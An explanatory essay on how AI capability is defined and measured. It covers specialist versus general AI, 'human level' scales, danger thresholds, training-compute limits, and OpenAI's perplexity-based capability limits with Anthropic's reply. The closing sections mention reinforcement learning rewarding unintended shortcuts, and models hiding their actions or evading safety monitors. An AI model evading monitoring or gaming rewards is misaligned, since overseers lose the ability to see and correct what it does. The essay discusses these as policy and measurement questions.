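They then argue that specialists will beat generalists. One reason is that resources are finite, so a system can't use the same resources for two tasks at once. Training a model on several tasks can also make it worse at each of them if the tasks require conflicting changes to its parameters, which researchers call negative transfer. Their main example is AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built specifically to predict the shapes of proteins and which far surpassed earlier methods. They think an AI that also had to fold laundry would probably be worse at predicting those shapes.

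The argument from finite resources works only when tasks have little in common. If two tasks each need 20 units of their own training plus 60 units that are the same for both, two specialists need 160 units in total and one generalist needs 100. With ten such tasks, the specialists need 800 units and the generalist 260. If the tasks share nothing, a generalist needs as much training as the specialists combined, and it may cost more to run because it carries skills that a given job doesn't use. Writing a contract and summarising one share a great deal, unlike protein folding and laundry, which probably share very little.

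Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the no free lunch theorem, but the theorem doesn't show that specialists do better on the problems people actually have. They allow that, despite their prediction about laundry and proteins, a combined system might keep up if it developed specialised parts. They give as an example language models that send each piece of text through only some of their parameters. This exception makes the prediction hard to refute, because a general model that matched every specialist could be one with specialised parts, even though a buyer would still be getting one model that does everything.

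OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), holds nearly the opposite view. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that most AI methods use intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he reports that one of these models started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics once it predicted text well enough. That is strong evidence that a broad model can excel in a difficult field, but it doesn't show that breadth caused the success, since developers also train such models heavily on mathematics.

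Evidence from robots is more mixed, since the general model in Mao and colleagues' household tests did better on average but worse amid disturbances.

### General or universal?

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had already objected to LeCun's position in December 2025, and Elon Musk agreed with him. They said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence, as Legg and Hutter measure it, means doing well in every environment that a computer could generate. Hassabis and Musk claim only that the human brain, like an idealised computer, could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data.

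Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people are neither universal nor general. Even if a brain could in principle learn anything computable, people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

A patient person with enough paper could carry out a chess program by hand and so play better than Carlsen. But if the program performs a billion simple operations a second and the person performs one, the person would need about 32 years to reproduce one second of the program's computation. The person has the ability that Hassabis describes but could never use it in a tournament. The limits that Goldfeder and colleagues emphasise therefore matter more than that ability for deciding whether an agent can do a job.

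The claim about the tiny fraction of problems is less convincing. There are about 10³⁰⁸ different rules for turning ten yes-or-no facts into one yes-or-no answer. Nearly all of them follow no pattern, so learning one means memorising 1,024 separate cases. Being unable to learn most of these rules is no handicap, because hardly anyone would ever need them. People's failures at chess and echolocation are better evidence of specialisation, because somebody or something does those tasks well.

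### Which tasks are important?

Goldfeder and colleagues propose aiming for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" instead of AGI. Such an AI could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, as well as learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly an agent learns new skills, not by how many it already has.

This avoids an endless list of tests but still uses human ability as the benchmark. An agent must eventually do better than people at everything they can do, which is a higher standard than matching a well-educated adult. The paper is also inconsistent about which tasks count. Its abstract includes only important things that people can do, while its formal definition includes anything people can do, plus useful tasks that they can't.

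Someone therefore has to decide what is important. Goldfeder and colleagues mention economic value and social agreement as possible criteria and leave the choice to others, saying that it hardly affects their argument. But the choice affects what their target covers a great deal. If importance means economic value, the target covers much the same work as OpenAI's charter. If a society decides what is important by agreement, a skill such as comforting the dying might count for more than people are paid for it.

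Measuring how fast an agent learns requires the same decision. Suppose one agent learns three tasks in 1, 1 and 100 hours, and another takes 20 hours for each. The first is much faster at a typical task, but the second masters all three in 60 hours instead of 102. Which agent adapts better depends on how much the third task matters. It also depends on what failure rate is acceptable, since an agent may learn to fold towels adequately in an hour and then need weeks to become reliable.

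Only some jobs, such as running a household, require fast learning. But it has an advantage as a goal for the whole field, because developers can pursue it without knowing which jobs will exist in ten years.

### What "human level" means

People differ from one another so much that "human level" is vague even for a single ability. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to make it precise by using the whole world's population as the reference. Several of them also worked on ADeLe, the method that rates questions on 18 scales of demand. They want each level on those scales to correspond to the share of people who could answer a question of that difficulty:

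p = B^(−L)

Here p is the share of the world's population that would succeed, L is the level, and B is the base. ADeLe's designers had assumed a base of about 10 for every scale, so that about a tenth as many people would succeed at each level as at the one below. An AI that could answer level 2 questions would then be doing what about one person in a hundred can do.

Romero and colleagues took questions with known human success rates from school tests, reasoning puzzles and a large British health study. None of these samples represents the world's population, so they asked language models to estimate what share of all people would succeed, allowing for differences in age, schooling, language and health. Comparing these estimates with the ADeLe levels gave a base of about 32 for volume, 17 for attention, 6.7 for knowing the limits of one's own knowledge, 5.1 for knowledge, and close to 1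 for comprehension.

These differences are large by level 5. With a base of 10, one person in 100,000 would succeed, or about 83,000 people worldwide. With a base of 5.1, about 2.4 million would succeed, and with a base of 32, about 250. A model that scored 4 for both knowledge and attention would therefore be further above most people in one than in the other. A base of 1 means that the supposedly harder questions were no harder for people, so a high comprehension score may not be impressive.

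The exact bases are unreliable. Romero and colleagues tested the language models by asking them to predict a whole sample's results from those of one group within it, such as its younger members. On the reasoning puzzles, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 for simply using the group's own results. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, the error was 12 to 16 points. The models' estimates there correlated with the true results at about 0.5 to 0.7, whereas the groups' own results had an average correlation of about 0.83, so the models' adjustments apparently made the ranking of questions worse.

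Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of the world's population, so nobody can check the final step. Few of the questions were very hard, so the figures for level 5 are extrapolations. On the scale for understanding other people, harder questions even appeared easier, probably because there were too few examples. The broader result that the scales have different bases is more secure than the numbers, since it would be surprising if all 18 had the same one.

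Someone who says an AI has reached human level should name the ability, the population it is compared with, and the share of that population it outperforms. An AI that answers medical questions better than 90% of the world's adults may still know less than most doctors. A patient choosing between the AI and a doctor cares only about the comparison with doctors.

### Why people remain the reference

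Romero and colleagues still want to compare AI with people, partly because the comparison helps predict when AI can automate work that people now do. Another reason is that policy-makers and the public have a good sense of what people can do but little idea what a score on a technical scale means.

The simplest version of the first reason comes from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, who proposed in 2005 that a system with human-level intelligence should be able to do the jobs for which people get paid. This is a sensible test because employers designed those jobs for people. A job description lists the duties but leaves out most of the abilities that the employer takes for granted, such as noticing a fire, remembering last week's conversation and walking upstairs. Professional exams, licences and the courts' idea of reasonable care are also meant for people. An AI that has to do such a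 job exactly as it was designed needs nearly all the abilities that the employer assumed.

Employers can also change the job. Suppose an AI can do 95% of a receptionist's work. A small clinic with one receptionist still needs somebody at the desk for the remaining 5%. A hospital with ten receptionists could pool the remaining work, which adds up to half of one person's time. In practice it would need more than that, because two visitors may need help at the same moment. The AI therefore comes much closer to replacing people in the hospital than in the clinic, although it is equally intelligent in both.

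Human-level intelligence is most useful as a benchmark for judging whether AI can take over a job as it stands. It is a worse guide to what AI can accomplish once people reorganise the work, as they did when they began selling coffee from vending machines.

### Limits for each kind of danger

The same reasoning applies to harmful tasks. A danger threshold is the level of capability an AI needs to do such a task or help with it. An AI can be dangerous even if it usually fails. An office would not use an assistant that succeeded in 5% of its attempts, but a criminal who could try 50 times without getting caught would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. A safe limit therefore has to be well below the level at which an AI becomes reliable.

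Several AI companies' safety frameworks set separate thresholds for each kind of danger. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" level for weapons if it gives meaningful help to someone with only basic technical training who wants to make a known biological or chemical threat. For self-improvement, "High" means the model helps OpenAI's researchers as much as if each had a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One sign of the "Critical" level for self-improvement is that AI produces a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

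These thresholds are also defined in terms of people, but each one specifies which people and what they are trying to do. This makes them much more useful than "human level" for deciding on safeguards. If a model passes the threshold for weapons, its developer knows to restrict answers about pathogens but not answers about tax.

Testing for each danger is difficult because the developer has to find out what a model can do when someone tries hard to misuse it, but can rarely carry out the harmful task as a test. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had passed a threshold for weapons-related capabilities. A list of dangers also gives no protection against dangers that nobody thought to include.

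Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and systems with listed "precursor" traits. If people could no longer control a superintelligent system once it existed, a ban on superintelligence alone would take effect too late, so a law of this kind needs to apply before AI reaches that level.

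Abilities that lead towards superintelligence may also be useful in ordinary work. A law that treated skill at AI research as a precursor to superintelligence, for example, might also cover a model that programmers use to fix bugs. An article in *Reason* magazine argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. A law that applied only at a later stage of development would exempt more existing systems but leave less time to react.

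### A limit on training compute

A single yardstick avoids the need to list dangers. The most common one in law is training compute, the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A California law of 2025 uses 10²⁶ in its definition of a frontier model. For a language model, a common estimate is

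C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Llama-3.1-405B, with about 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, used roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

Developers can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, and inspectors could check it by tracking chips. Some people who want an international halt to superintelligence research would therefore use training compute to define what is banned. But compute doesn't measure what a model can do. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, developers could reach the same performance with an eighth of the compute after two years. Unless legislators kept lowering the compute limit, it would allow more capable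 models every year.

### Perplexity as a measure of intelligence

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ".

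Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the score depends only on the probability p it gave to the token that actually came next. Over n tokens,

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

and perplexity is e to that power. Suppose the four tokens that came next had probabilities of 50%, 25%, 50% and 25%. The log-perplexity is 1.04 and the perplexity is about 2.8, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Lower is better. Researchers also call log-perplexity the loss, and measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

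Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures a week before the proposal. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, explains that OpenAI measured them on its internal source code. The last column below gives the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to the correct next tokens, assuming natural logarithms.

| What overfeed.news reports | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
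|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

These small steps multiply over a long text. Moving from 0.91 to 0.76 makes a correct passage of 100 tokens about three million times as probable. Perplexity also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on compute does not account for. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to compute for that reason.

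It is much less clear how perplexity could measure AI relative to people. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people are worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models of the time. By this measure, AI passed people long before it could do most of their work. To express a given level beyond people as a perplexity, someone would have to know which abilities appear at which perplexity. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted this for the models in OpenAI's chart.

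Models from different companies are also hard to compare, because they divide text into different tokens. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* describes a correction that adds up the loss over a whole text and then divides it by a common number of tokens. For example, one model may split a text into 1,000 tokens and have a perplexity of 3, while another splits it into 800 and has a perplexity of 3.5. The second model has a higher perplexity but a lower total loss, and dividing that loss by 1,000 tokens gives a corrected perplexity of 2.7.

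*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a model with lower perplexity doesn't always make more correct predictions. Suppose two models each predict ten tokens. The first ranks the right token highest nine times, with a probability of 60%, but gives it only 0.1% the tenth time. The second ranks it highest eight times, also with 60%, and gives it 30% the other two times. The first model makes half as many mistakes but has a perplexity of 3.2, compared with 1.9 for the second, because perplexity heavily penalises giving the right token a very low probability.

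### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Altman and Brockman's proposal four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but argued that it has three drawbacks as a limit.

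The most serious is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the figures that Anthropic gives, with scores on a capability index that it calls AECI:

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
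| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

OpenAI's own data support Kaplan on this point. thezvi notes that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Within that period, the length of software tasks that OpenAI's models could complete at a 50% success rate rose from about five minutes for GPT-4 to more than two hours for GPT-5. A limit based only on perplexity would have reflected almost none of this progress. By Kaplan's account, however, Pachocki wanted to combine loss with other measurements.

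Kaplan's second drawback, as oaoage summarises it, is that developers can shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. The third is that a limit on loss would push them towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. A company that had reached the limit could stop improving prediction and spend its money on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results and so can also reward unintended ways of getting them.

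Constantin points out that the proposal also doesn't give the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as the proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is true of the text so far, because a limit with no starting value doesn't forbid anything. But Altman and Brockman do say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

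This criterion compares an AI with the people and tools that watch it, not with people in general. Perplexity alone can't measure it, because two models with the same perplexity may differ in how well they hide what they are doing. oaoage reports that Anthropic wants to combine a measure of overall capability with measures of a model's ability to evade monitoring and of how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds measures of how much AI research AI does itself and how well people oversee its actions. If a company improves its monitors so that they catch 99.9% of the harmful actions a model attempts instead of 99%, it might safely allow a more capable model. If the next model learns to evade the monitors, the company may have to stop sooner, even if that model predicts text no better than the last one.
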